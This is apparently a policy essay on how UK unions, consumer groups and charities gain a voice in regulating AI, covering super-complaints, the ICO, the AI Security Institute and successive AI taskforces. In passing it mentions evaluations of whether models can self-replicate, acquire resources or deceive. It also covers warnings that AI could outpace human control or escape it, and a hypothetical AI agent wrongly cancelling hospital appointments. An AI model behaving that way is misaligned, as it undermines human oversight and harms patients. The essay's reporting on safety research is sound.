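Trade unions have a stronger position at the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work, because ministers must consult employees' organisations about some appointments to its governing board. Under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, ministers must appoint three board members after consulting employers' organisations and three after consulting organisations that represent employees. The unions can suggest candidates, but the minister chooses the members.

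Board members see HSE's plans and budget and vote on its strategy. No rule sets out how HSE must reply to them, because they help make the decision. They also share responsibility for it, and may find it awkward to publicly attack a plan they helped approve. The board doesn't normally decide individual cases, and it cannot make ministers provide money. Governments cut HSE's funding heavily in the 2010s, and the members appointed from the union side could not prevent the cuts.

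HSE's remit would cover some uses of AI, such as shift-scheduling software that leaves workers exhausted or ill with stress, but not normally software that rejects job applicants unfairly.

The Low Pay Commission, which advises the government on the minimum wage, gives unions a different kind of seat. By law, ministers should appoint a balance of people with experience of unions, people with experience of business and others with relevant knowledge, and in practice they appoint three of each. The commissioners gather evidence, commission research, visit employers and workers, and recommend a rate. The government can reject the recommendation but must tell Parliament why. This is a stronger duty than the FCA owes to its panel, because the explanation is public and concerns a specific piece of advice.

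The two sides have usually agreed on the figure. One likely reason is that they bargain over a single number, so a union that wants 50p more and an employer that wants 10p more can settle somewhere in between. They also know they will meet again next year, when they can see what the last increase did to jobs. Many questions about AI have no such middle point, such as whether to allow or ban software that reads emotions from faces. But a similar commission could probably deal with narrower questions, such as how long employers must keep records of automated rejections.

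Ministers also decide what the Low Pay Commission discusses. In 2015 the chancellor, George Osborne, announced a "national living wage" for older workers, with a target of 60% of median earnings by 2020. The commission had not recommended it, and its task for those workers became mainly to advise on how quickly to reach the target.

### Super-complaints

All of these seats depend to some extent on an agenda that somebody else sets, but a super-complaint does not. Parliament created the first super-complaint power in the Enterprise Act 2002 and later extended the idea to other fields.

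| | Enterprise Act 2002 | Financial services | Online Safety Act 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers | Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) | FCA | Ofcom |
| Who can complain | Consumer bodies that ministers have designated | Consumer bodies that the Treasury has designated | Any organisation that passes four tests |
| What the complaint is about | A feature of a market that appears to harm consumers significantly | The same, for financial services | A feature of an online service, or conduct by its provider, that creates a material risk of significant harm or another significant adverse effect |
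| Time allowed | 90 days | 90 days | 30 days to decide who is eligible, then 90 days to respond |

The best-known super-complaint concerned payment protection insurance, which was supposed to cover loan repayments if the borrower fell ill or lost their job. Citizens Advice complained in 2005 that the policies were expensive and often useless to their buyers. The complaint led to a market study and then a competition inquiry, and the authorities eventually restricted how lenders could sell the insurance. Banks also paid tens of billions of pounds in compensation, although most of that came through the financial regulator, the ombudsman and the courts.

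The 90-day limit covers the regulator's response but not any remedy. In September 2016 the consumer organisation Which? brought a super-complaint to the Payment Systems Regulator about scams that trick people into transferring money from their bank accounts. The regulator replied within 90 days, but rules requiring banks to reimburse most victims did not take effect until October 2024, eight years after the complaint.

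The newest version covers online services. The UK Government's *The Online Safety Super-Complaints (Eligibility and Procedural Matters) Regulations 2025* (2025) came into force on 31 December 2025, while Ofcom's *Online safety super-complaints* (2026) gives the starting date as 1 January 2026. In the older schemes, ministers decide in advance which bodies can complain. Here Ofcom judges each organisation when it submits a complaint. The organisation must

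- represent users of online services, the public or a particular group of either;
- be reliably independent of the services that Ofcom regulates;
- routinely make a significant contribution, as an expert, to public discussion of online safety;
- be likely to take proper account of Ofcom's guidance.

An organisation can take money from a technology company, or have someone from one involved in its governance, and still pass the test of independence, as long as its make-up and rules keep it independent. This matters for AI because many of the groups with technical knowledge have had some industry funding. When Ofcom tests for expertise, it has to ignore anything the organisation has posted on social media, so a large following does not count.

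The complaint must identify the services concerned and include relevant, current and objective evidence that Ofcom can check. If it concerns only one service or company, the organisation must explain why the issue is particularly important or affects a particularly large number of people. An organisation normally has to wait six months before bringing another complaint. Ofcom may reject a complaint if a court or another regulator is already considering some or all of the matter. If the organisation is eligible, Ofcom must publish a summary of the complaint, its response and its reasons, even when it rejects the complaint.

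Which? supported the scheme but thought Ofcom's draft guidance would keep out organisations with good evidence. Its response (Which?, 2025) gave AI as an example of a new harm that new organisations might form to tackle. Such a group might have to spend years commenting in public before it could complain about a problem that was already hurting people. An established charity for older people could have the same difficulty if it had never published anything on online safety. Which? also objected to the draft's request for evidence from the previous 12 months, and to a list of research methods that included randomised trials, which few charities can afford.

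It can also be hard to prove that an AI system caused a harm. Which? described a recommendation system that shows fraudulent content to particular kinds of people. A complainant might be able to show who saw the content, but could not prove that the system was responsible without access to it. Which? therefore wanted Ofcom to ask for evidence linking a feature to a harm only "where feasible".

In reply, Ofcom's *Statement* (February 2026) clarified when organisations could use older evidence. It did not relax the test of expertise, because the regulations require an organisation to meet all four criteria and Ofcom has no power to change the regulations. An organisation that does not meet them all can still write to Ofcom, which may look into the matter informally.

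The rules still let a new group take part. When several organisations complain together, Ofcom only has to check that the lead organisation is eligible. A small group that studies AI companions could supply the evidence while an established children's charity led the complaint. The six-month wait would not apply to the small group, because it had not led. The Middle Tech Coalition, an industry group, disliked this arrangement because it feared complaints from "less valid" organisations. The Antisemitism Policy Trust wanted Ofcom to vet every organisation that joined a complaint, but Ofcom kept to the regulations.

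By 16 July 2026 Ofcom had received no super-complaints, about AI or anything else, according to Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026). Half a year is a short time to gather the evidence Ofcom wants, so this doesn't yet show that the scheme has failed. Organisations with an urgent problem may also have faster ways to get Ofcom's attention.

In January 2026, for example, reports spread that people were using Grok, the AI chatbot on the social network X, to make sexual images of real people without their consent. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, said that Grok had produced such images of children as well as adults. Ofcom then opened a formal investigation into X, as PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* (2026) reported. Ofcom (2026) says it contacted X on 5 January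 and began the investigation on 12 January. A super-complaint on the same subject could have taken until May to get a response. But Ofcom had no fixed period in which to publish a reasoned reply when the Molly Rose Foundation, a charity that works to prevent suicide among young people, wrote to its chief executive about Meta's chatbots having romantic conversations with children.

Super-complaints are probably better suited to problems that build up slowly and don't make the news. But the online scheme covers only some AI systems. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* explains that a chatbot comes under the Act if it meets the legal definition of a regulated service or forms part of one. Regulated services include search services and services on which users share content with each other. A program that an employer runs on its own computers to sort job applications is neither.

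### Data protection and the proposed ombudsman

Data protection law covers far more AI systems, because so many use personal data, but it gives organisations a weaker right to complain. A charity can complain to the ICO, the data protection regulator, on behalf of someone who has authorised it. European data protection law also allowed each country to let suitable organisations complain, or go to court, without such authorisation. The UK chose not to. It reviewed the decision after leaving the EU and confirmed it in February 2021.

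The government's reasons were defensible. The ICO can already investigate without a complaint, and ministers worried that collective claims would bring more litigation and higher costs for businesses. But the ICO's power to investigate only helps if it finds out about the problem and chooses to pursue it. The need for a named person matters most when people don't know that an AI system has made a decision about them, because they are unlikely to authorise a charity to complain about it. An organisation that finds a fault by testing the software may have good evidence but nobody to represent. It can still send the evidence to the ICO, but not as a complaint on someone's behalf.

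The Ada Lovelace Institute's proposed AI ombudsman would take complaints from individuals rather than organisations. The institute wanted it to help people with complaints about AI or direct them to the right regulator, and to tell regulators what it learned about the harms. The Financial Ombudsman Service shows how both roles can work. It can order a firm to pay compensation if the customer accepts its decision, and it regularly publishes figures on complaints about individual firms, which journalists, consumer groups and the FCA can use.

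An AI ombudsman would have more trouble deciding which complaints belonged to it. A customer who thinks a bank's software has wrongly refused a loan can already go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, and a second ombudsman might only add confusion. The case for a new one is much stronger in recruitment, which has no equivalent service. The government had not set one up by the May 2026 King's Speech, which outlined its plans for new laws and included no AI bill that might have created one.

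### A biased hiring tool

The adviser in the earlier example noticed that hiring software was rejecting people with gaps in their work history. In a fuller version of that example, the adviser works for a charity, forty of those rejected are women who took time off to care for children, and several other employers seem to use the same product.

The charity's first problem is that the ICO has no permanent consumer panel like the FCA's to take this to. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 provides for a temporary panel when the ICO prepares a statutory code of practice, with members who include people likely to be affected by the code or their representatives. This could be useful if the ICO were writing a code on automated decisions at the time, but the panel would consider the draft code, not this particular product.

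If the ICO had a permanent panel like the FCA's, a member might hear from the charity about the forty rejections in the first month and mention them when ICO staff present their plans on recruitment. In the second month, the panel might include the problem in its report to the board as one of its two or three themes, and the board could then ask staff to look into it. By the fourth or fifth month, the ICO might have added a warning about career gaps to its draft guidance, before any employer had seen it. That could protect applicants to hundreds of companies.

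But the panel could not make the ICO investigate the supplier or demand the supplier's test results. It also would not represent the forty women, since such panels deal with policy, not individual cases. If the board preferred to wait for more evidence, the charity might never find out that anyone had discussed the matter.

A super-complaint would get the charity a public answer, but the CMA, FCA and Ofcom schemes do not cover its case. The CMA's scheme concerns harm to consumers, and the software supplier's customer is the employer, while the rejected applicants have bought nothing. The FCA's covers financial services, and Ofcom's covers regulated online services, which do not include an employer's private ranking software.

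The result would be different if the facts changed slightly. Suppose the same ranking system runs on a large jobs website where users post profiles and messages for each other to see, and it hides the profiles of people with career gaps from recruiters. The website may then count as a regulated service. Suppose also that the charity has a record of expert work on online safety, or finds a lead organisation with one, and submits the complaint on 1 March 2027.

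Ofcom has until 31 March to decide whether the charity is eligible, and until 29 June to respond, unless it pauses the deadline to ask for more information. The charity has to show that the website's ranking feature creates a risk of significant harm or has some other significant adverse impact. The second ground is safer, because "harm" in the Online Safety Act means physical or psychological harm, and a lost chance of a job may cause neither. As only one website is involved, the charity also has to show that the case is particularly important or affects a very large number of people. Forty rejections would not be enough by themselves, so the charity might create matched pairs of profiles, identical except for a two-year gap, and record how often each one appeared in recruiters' searches.

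Ofcom could still reject the complaint if the ICO or the equality regulator was already looking into the matter. Which? asked Ofcom to reject complaints on that ground only if there was no public interest in considering them. Even if Ofcom accepted everything the charity said, the regulations would require it to respond with reasons, but not to order a change to the software.

In the original case, the charity's simplest and most practical route is probably to ask one of the forty women to authorise a complaint to the ICO, and to send the other cases as supporting evidence with the other women's consent. The charity might also help her bring a discrimination claim. Either step would address the decision about her and might lead to a wider investigation, but neither would give the charity a regular role in the ICO's work.

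### What AI regulators offered by 2026

The government could have filled some of these gaps in February 2024, when it published its response to the consultation on the AI White Paper. It kept the plan to rely on existing regulators, gave them £10 million to improve their knowledge of AI, and asked some of them to publish their approach by the end of April. It also announced a steering committee to coordinate their work, but the members would come from the government and the regulators, so there was no seat for a union or a consumer group.

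Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election proposed binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, and the 2024 King's Speech contained a more tentative version of that promise. As Jones (2026) pointed out in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, the speech of 13 May 2026 announced bills on subjects including cybersecurity, digital identity and facial recognition, but none on AI in general. This left civil society with no obvious bill to which a friendly member of Parliament could add a new panel or a right to complain about AI. Supporters of such measures would have to try to fit them into narrower legislation.

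Regulators have instead been asking for views. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together the ICO, Ofcom, the CMA and the FCA. In 2026 it ran a project called "Consumer interest and AI", with two calls for views aimed particularly at consumer groups and civil society, according to Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). In the first, which closed on 3 July, the DRCF asked how consumers approach the risks of generative AI and of AI agents, which carry out tasks on a person's behalf, and how far consumers would accept risks in return for benefits. In the second, which closed on 2 September, it asked about ways to manage the risks without unduly restricting AI's opportunities and growth.

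These calls are better targeted than a general consultation, and consumer groups may well have evidence on both questions. But both questions assume that consumers are deciding whether to adopt AI, and someone rejected by an employer's software never made that choice. The HSE and the Equality and Human Rights Commission, two of the regulators that matter most for AI at work, are not members of the forum.

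The DRCF's June event in Parliament, held with a cross-party group of MPs and peers, had a similar arrangement. Officials from the four regulators sat on the panel. People from civil society, industry and universities sat in the audience and could ask questions at the end, but they had no right to a reply afterwards.

Companies are getting more regular contact with regulators. In June 2026 the government announced "AI Growth Labs", new sandboxes in which firms can also discuss the rules directly with regulators. Legal services were to come first, with other sectors to follow later in the year. Osborne Clarke reports that the ICO agreed to work on the scheme with three regulators of legal services. A company in one of these labs may talk to officials for months while they work out how the rules apply to its product. Clients of a legal chatbot have as much interest in that discussion as the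 firm that sells it. A simple improvement would be to include an advice charity in each lab, with access to the test results and a right to comment before the regulators decide what to allow.

### Consultation at work

Trade unions have put much of their effort into a different channel, between workers and their employers. In April 2024 the TUC published a draft Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill, produced by a taskforce it had set up the previous year. The bill would make employers assess the risks of an AI system before using it for important decisions about workers, and consult unions or other representatives about high-risk uses. Workers could ask for an explanation of a decision and for a human to reconsider it. The bill would also make discrimination claims easier to bring. Once there was reason to think that a system had discriminated, the employer would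 have to prove that it had not.

No government has turned the draft into law. In July 2026 the TUC asked for it again in evidence to the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. The TUC's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* argues that many organisations have adopted AI widely but not deeply and have gained little from it because they left workers out of the decisions. Workers know how a task is really done, so they can often tell whether a tool will help and notice when it goes wrong.

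This is plausible, but the TUC supports it with mixed evidence. It cites a finding by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI than without it. The study used tools from early 2025, which were a poor guide to what programmers had by the summer of 2026. The argument for consulting workers doesn't depend on AI performing badly, because if a tool works extremely well, the staff whose jobs it changes have at least as much reason to want a say.

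The TUC now wants to go beyond consultation to collective bargaining. An employer that consults has to listen but can then do as it planned, while one that bargains collectively has to negotiate, and the union may be able to take industrial action if they can't agree. Unions can use a legal procedure to force an employer to recognise them for bargaining over pay, hours and holidays, and the TUC wants the law to add new technology and AI to that list.

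Employers that recognise a union must already consult its safety representatives about the health and safety consequences of new technology, including at the planning stage. A representative in a warehouse could therefore ask what a new scheduling system will do to rest breaks. The duty does not cover a system that is unfair but poses no risk to health or safety.

Rights of this kind do not give unions a voice in regulation, even if the official who uses them also deals with a regulator. Consultation at work covers one employer's system and the people who work there, so a union that persuades one warehouse to switch off a feature does not change what other warehouses do. It can deal with details that no regulator would reach, such as whether the software should count a visit to the toilet as idle time. A place in a regulator's work concerns the rules for every employer, and perhaps for the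 supplier that sells the same system to all of them.

Workplace consultation can also leave out the people a system affects most. In the hiring case, the rejected applicants would not belong to the company's union. People who work through apps can be left out too. The TUC cites Oxford University research which found that, after Uber introduced a new pay algorithm in 2023, drivers' hourly income fell from more than £22 to just over £19 before costs. The TUC says such workers have little chance of redress or collective negotiation when companies refuse to treat them as employees. A regulator that understood the algorithm could help them more than a duty on employers to consult.

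In its July submission, the TUC does ask for some places in public bodies. It wants the government to require worker engagement in the governance of UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of research, and formal union representation in AI training programmes. It also wants ministers to bring back the Public Services Forum, where unions and the government used to discuss changes to public services.

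The proposal would give the CMA and the ICO an explicit "pro-worker mandate" instead of union seats. Those regulators would then have to consider workers even when no union was present, and a union could cite the mandate if it believed that a regulator had ignored workers. But the regulators would still need to find out which systems employers were using and how those systems affected people, and the proposal does not oblige them to ask the unions.

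## The Foundation Model Taskforce and its successors

The Foundation Model Taskforce was a team inside the science and technology department, with no statutory basis. Its first progress report, published after it was renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce, described it as "a start-up inside government" (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). A minister could have added a consumer group to it by letter, whereas giving organisations a right to complain to Ofcom took an Act of Parliament and a set of regulations. But ministers could also change the Taskforce's membership whenever they liked, so any group they invited would have had no right to stay.

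AI companies had early access to the prime minister. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the present institute to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. By Sunak's account, they warned him that progress was speeding up and would have large effects on employment, national security and the business of government. No union attended, although the discussion covered employment. The meeting took place in May, between the Taskforce's launch and its turn towards safety research in June.

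The Taskforce's chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, reported to both the prime minister and the technology secretary. The UK government promised him the initial £100 million and the same "agility and delegated authority" as the Covid vaccines taskforce. The ordinary rules on spending and conflicts of interest still applied, and ministers in the technology department answered to Parliament for the work.

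Hogarth put much of his effort into hiring. When he arrived, the department had only one researcher, with three years' experience, working on the most advanced AI. By the end of October 2023, the team had 150 years of combined experience, some of it gained at the companies whose models they would test.

### The board and the partners

In September 2023 the Taskforce named the first seven members of its advisory board. Three worked in national security: Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser; Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ; and Alex van Someren, the government's chief scientific adviser for national security. Two others, Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, were leading AI researchers. The vice-chair, Matt Clifford, had co-founded an investment firm and was helping to organise the AI Safety Summit.

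The remaining member, Helen Stokes-Lampard, was a GP who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, the umbrella body for doctors' professional colleges. The Taskforce wanted someone who could speak about the use of AI "on the frontlines of society". She came closest of the seven members to representing the people affected by AI, since a GP may well see patients who have followed a chatbot's bad advice. But no patients' group had chosen her, and none of the seven came from a trade union, a consumer group or an organisation for vulnerable people.

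The Taskforce said it would add members later. In May 2024, the *Fourth progress report* of its successor, the AI Security Institute, still described the board as made up of "National Security, technical and other specialists".

The Taskforce also had 11 partner organisations by the end of October 2023, most of which tested AI systems or studied their dangerous uses. ARC Evals examined whether a model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help, Apollo Research looked for deceptive behaviour, and Trail of Bits worked on cybersecurity. The others included RAND, a large American research organisation, and the Center for AI Safety, which works to reduce large-scale risks. Several were non-profits with a cause, so the Taskforce did work with civil society in a broad sense, but none of the 11 was among the consumer groups and unions that the Ada Lovelace Institute had named in Recommendation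 10.

One partner, the Collective Intelligence Project, is a non-profit that develops new ways of governing powerful technology and specialises in involving the public. Its co-founders, Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, joined the Taskforce on secondment to help develop "social evaluations" of advanced models. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. A social evaluation might check whether a chatbot gives worse debt advice to someone who writes in broken English.

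The Project had relevant experience. In October 2023 it published an experiment with Anthropic in which about 1,000 Americans helped write the principles for a chatbot. The Frontier AI Taskforce's second progress report (2023) listed this kind of work among recent publications by its team and partners. But people on secondment join the host's staff and answer to its managers. Siddarth and Huang could improve the tests, but they had no members to report back to, and the arrangement gave other organisations no way to take part.

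The Taskforce also recruited Rumman Chowdhury, an expert in evaluating the social harms of AI. That summer, she had helped lead a public event at a hacking conference, where more than 2,000 people tried to make chatbots misbehave. The Taskforce planned demonstrations at the Summit on four subjects: societal harm, misuse, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. It was therefore studying social harms, but with experts it had chosen itself.

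### Bias leaves the remit

The Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and kept social harms in its plans. The institute's list of tests, published in February 2024, included societal impacts as one of its main headings. But the first results, in May 2024, covered cyberattacks, chemical and biological knowledge, the strength of models' safeguards, and systems that act on their own, with nothing on discrimination or work.

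One round of testing is weak evidence that social harms were neglected, and these harms are harder to measure than a model's knowledge of chemistry. Researchers can test that knowledge by asking questions and marking the answers, but whether the model treats women's job applications unfairly depends partly on what an employer asks it to do and whether anyone checks the result.

In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the body the AI Security Institute and narrowed its remit. It would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crimes including fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The Ada Lovelace Institute objected to dropping bias from the remit.

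There is a reasonable case for the change. The data protection and equality regulators already deal with discrimination, but no regulator has staff who can test whether a new model would help someone to build a weapon. Skilled researchers are scarce, and the institute could easily have given them too many subjects to cover. However, the regulators mostly examine one employer or one product at a time, and the institute is much better placed to find a bias in a foundation model that dozens of hiring products share. Unions and equality groups also have plenty of evidence about bias, so removing it from the institute's work left them with less to offer.

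The AI Security Institute still does some work on social effects. In June 2026, under the heading "Human Influence", it published RealityTest, which measures whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked, in text and speech and in five languages. A charity worried about chatbots misleading lonely people would have something to discuss with that team, but one worried about hiring software would probably have to go elsewhere. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the areas it has tested since 2023 as "critical to national security and public safety".

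### Grants for research

The institute also funds outsiders. In May 2024 it announced a programme to make society more resilient to AI risks, arguing that many dangers come from how people use a model rather than the model itself. The programme led to the Systemic Safety Grants of up to £200,000 each, and the AI Security Institute announced 20 recipients in April 2025.

These grants pay for research and are not a funded channel. Suppose an advice charity received £150,000 to study how people in debt use chatbots. It could hire a researcher, interview clients and publish results that might be very useful. But the grant would not give the charity a place in discussions of what the institute should test next, or oblige officials to reply to the findings, and the money would stop when the project ended.

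A larger scheme, the Alignment Project, began in July 2025 and funds technical research on keeping AI systems under control. Anthropic is among its backers. The UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* mentions this partnership because Sunak was taking a job with the company after leaving office. The partnership gives the institute a working relationship with a firm whose models it evaluates, and the institute has no comparable relationship with a consumer body. Sharing the cost of expensive research with a company is sensible, though, and doesn't show that anyone influenced a test.

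Representation would be cheap by comparison. 0.1% of the Taskforce's original £100 million, or £100,000, would pay for one or two policy officers to read papers, consult their organisation's members and attend meetings.

### What outsiders could do, and what has to stay secret

The institute has better reasons for secrecy than most regulators have. A detailed account of how a model helped with a biological weapon could help someone build one. Companies voluntarily let the institute test unreleased products, and could stop if details leaked. Some of its work also depends on foreign governments. Granados Hernández, in *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, links the institute's close partnership with the US government to Britain's membership of Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing network of five English-speaking countries.

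How far these reasons justify excluding civil society depends on the task. Suppose an advice charity notices that more of its older clients are losing money to phone calls in which a computer imitates a grandchild's voice. Fraud is within the institute's remit, so the charity might want to take part in several stages of the work.

The charity would want the institute to make this kind of fraud a priority. The institute has little need for secrecy about its priorities, since it has already published the types of test it was developing and the risks it would measure. Twice a year it could show a public advisory board a draft list of priorities, leaving out anything based on secret intelligence, and explain why it had rejected any of the board's suggestions. Criminals might learn from the list that nobody was testing for a particular scam, but broad headings would reveal very little. The institute's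 remit is a bigger obstacle, because a board could ask for work on bias every year and officials could reply each time that ministers had ruled it out.

The exact questions used to test AI models often need to stay secret, because a company that saw them could train its model to pass. An advice charity could still help by supplying fifty anonymised accounts of real calls, which researchers could turn into test cases without showing the charity the final wording. The institute based RealityTest on how real users ask a system whether it is human, so it already recognises the value of such material. It has also released its testing software, Inspect, to the public, though a charity would need a programmer to make much use of it. An advice charity would have nothing to add to tests on pathogens.

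**Reporting harm.** Security is a poor reason to keep anyone out at this stage, because the institute is only receiving information. The charity holds the confidential details, which are its clients' names and bank details. When the government launched the institute in 2023, it said the institute would help to set up a clear way for academics and the public to report harms from AI systems already in use. A good reporting system would give each report a reference number and a named official, and would tell the charity within about a month whether anyone was looking into it. The institute might still have to pass many reports on, since the fault may lie in a product built on the model.

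When reviewing the findings, the charity would want to know whether a new model agreed to write scripts for fraudulent calls, and whether the researchers had judged the result sensibly. If the company had not yet released the model, a leak could help criminals and hurt the company commercially. One answer is to give a few outside members security clearance. Britain already does something similar with the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, usually a senior barrister, who can see secret material and writes reports that ministers must lay before Parliament.

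However, clearance creates problems for representatives. A union official who can't tell the union about a worrying result may be able to argue about it in meetings, but can't ask members what they think. Vetting can also be slow, and may exclude people who have lived in Britain for only a few years. Over time, cleared members may come to think like the officials they meet.

Security clearance also does nothing to persuade a company to grant access. A firm might let an intelligence officer read its test results but refuse a union that is negotiating with its customers or a charity that is suing it. Members could stay out of discussions where they had a dispute with the company, but that might exclude the people who knew most about it. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. While access remains voluntary,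 officials have good reason to avoid antagonising companies. A legal duty to provide access would probably help outside reviewers more than security clearances would, because a company could no longer withdraw access when it objected to a reviewer.

**Deciding what to publish.** The charity would need enough information to warn its clients, but not the prompts that made the model produce a script. The institute has published results before, including those from joint evaluations of Anthropic and OpenAI models with its American counterpart in late 2024. But this practice is unwritten and could change. Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cites a newspaper report that the White House had reined in the American testing unit as security concerns grew. By August 2026, Congressman Khanna was complaining in *Khanna Letter to Commerce on CAISI* (2026) that some of the unit's results were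 "no longer being published".

A public advisory board could help at this last stage without seeing any secrets. The institute might give it a list of completed evaluations, with the date of each and a broad reason for withholding any unpublished ones. If eight of ten reports stayed secret for security reasons, the board could ask a reviewer with security clearance to check them. If the reason was commercial, it could ask why the information was still sensitive six months after the product went on sale. The board would need the reviewer to check evidence it can't see, and the reviewer would need the board to speak publicly.

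### A panel elsewhere in government

The government already runs a similar panel, the Responsible AI Advisory Panel, but its purpose is to advise on the public sector's own use of AI. It first met in March 2026. According to the Government Digital Service's *GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel*, it has an independent chair and 14 other outside members. They include Adam Cantwell-Corn, who leads the TUC's policy work on AI, and Justine Roberts, the founder of the parenting website Mumsnet. The Local Government Association has a place as an organisation. Ministers and senior officials also attend.

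The panel has given early advice to teams building a government voice service and AI tutoring tools. In the Government Digital Service's *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (2026), the panel's chair, Jeni Tennison, acknowledged that it is a pilot and that it can neither certify that public bodies are using AI responsibly nor represent all the communities that AI in public services affects. She planned to produce an independent report at the end of the panel's first term.

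This panel would be hard to copy directly, because a tutoring tool for schools involves fewer secrets than an unreleased model. The panel also has almost as many members from business and consultancy as from civil society, and it can't make a department follow its advice. Still, it shows that officials could find a union representative to consult on AI and schedule the meetings around a minister's other commitments.

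Similarly, the Cabinet Office announced in June, in *Business and civil society leaders brought together* (2026), that senior people from business and civil society would support the government's plans for a digital ID system. A month later, the government decided to bring the AI Security Institute into the centre of government as well.

### Andy Burnham's AI Taskforce

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and launched a second AI Taskforce on 24 July. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) gives its remit as transforming public services, promoting growth, and directing and carrying out the government's whole AI strategy. A place on it would probably matter more to a union than a place on the 2023 Taskforce, which tested models, because the new one decides what the government should do with them.

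Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, chairs the Taskforce and reports to the prime minister. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, leads it and attends Cabinet. The Taskforce reports to him and to Antonia Romeo, the head of the civil service. It sits in a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet under Louise Haigh, the first secretary of state. Responsibility for the AI Security Institute was to move to the same office because Burnham was abolishing the science and technology department as a separate body. At the end of November, the institute's website still described it as part of that department.

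The new AI Taskforce is again modelled on the vaccines taskforce, and some of the people are the same. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported that Ollie Ilott, who directed the 2023 Taskforce, would lead the new one's officials. In September, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would also be the new Taskforce's security adviser. She had joined the first Taskforce from OpenAI in 2023 and later became the institute's chief technology officer.

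These announcements name no trade union, consumer group or charity, and they don't describe a wider membership or how it would be chosen. Tech.eu's *UK government AI Taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance launches* (2026) noted that the government had given few details of the remit. The Taskforce may consult unions privately, and a small team of officials doesn't necessarily need outside members. But a union that wanted to object to a plan to use AI in job centres would have no published seat or terms of reference to rely on.

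In September, First Secretary of State Louise Haigh told the Trade Union Congress that people were right to worry about what AI meant for their jobs, and that the government had a "solemn duty" to reduce the risks (Haigh, 2026). Her office houses the Taskforce, and her audience was best placed to tell it about those worries, but she did not offer them a role in it in her remarks on AI.

Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, made a similar promise on 12 October. He recalled that laws protecting children in factories achieved little until 1833, when Parliament created an inspectorate of four people. He concluded that government has to protect "those who bear the costs" of new technology, and needs expert institutions to do so. This is a good argument for the AI Security Institute, which now has more than 100 technical experts. It is less help to anyone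 seeking a voice in the institute's work, because most British workers did not gain a general legal right to union safety representatives until the 1970s, well over a century after the first inspectors were appointed.

### The October measures and the November letter

On the day of Narayan's speech, the government announced steps to prepare for serious AI incidents. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes plans to expand the use of AI in cyber defence, after pilots helped find and fix more than 1,000 weaknesses in government systems. Officials would also work out how to respond when AI agents cause an incident, and explore whether to strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as hospitals and utilities. The changes might deal with AI systems that escape human control.

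The government also wanted a way to identify and report near misses, in which something goes wrong but causes no serious harm. It said it would work out the details of any measures with parliamentarians, "technical experts and the operators who would need to deliver them". Operators know what their systems can record, and a reporting rule written without their advice might require information they can't provide. But they have an interest in a narrow definition of a near miss, because each report takes time and may embarrass them.

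If an AI agent wrongly cancelled 300 hospital appointments one evening and staff restored them all by morning, the hospital's managers might record it as a software fault that had been fixed. A patients' group would probably call it a near miss, since people could have gone without treatment if the error had lasted a few more hours. The receptionist who spotted the problem might agree, but would want to know that they wouldn't lose their job for reporting it. British aviation has had a confidential reporting scheme for such cases since 1982, now run by a charity that is separate from the airlines and the regulator. Unions and patients' groups could help design a similar scheme for AI, and they wouldn't need security clearance to work on cases like the cancelled appointments.

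Civil society groups can still have indirect influence, because the government included parliamentarians. A union could ask a sympathetic MP to propose that the rules protect staff who report problems, or that officials consult workers and patients before defining a near miss. With no general AI bill on the way, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is a natural place for such an amendment. But an amendment gives a group only one chance to influence the rule, while operators will keep talking to officials after the bill passes.

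In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, dated 29 November, the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), warned of the growing risks from AI. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. Companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models, and the directors thought that AI improving itself without human involvement had come much closer in recent months. They saw no reliable evidence that current safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems.

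The AI Security Institute (2026) published the four-page letter the next day because Burnham had asked it to. Publication was clearly compatible with security in this case, but it depended on the prime minister. If he had preferred to keep the warning private, no outside board could have asked for it.

Burnham told a parliamentary committee that day that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out the guardrails he wanted other countries to accept ahead of Britain's G20 presidency. Developers would have to tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts would be able to check how developers managed those risks. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. The Budget had added £500 million for testing advanced AI, for AI-powered cyber defences and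 for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

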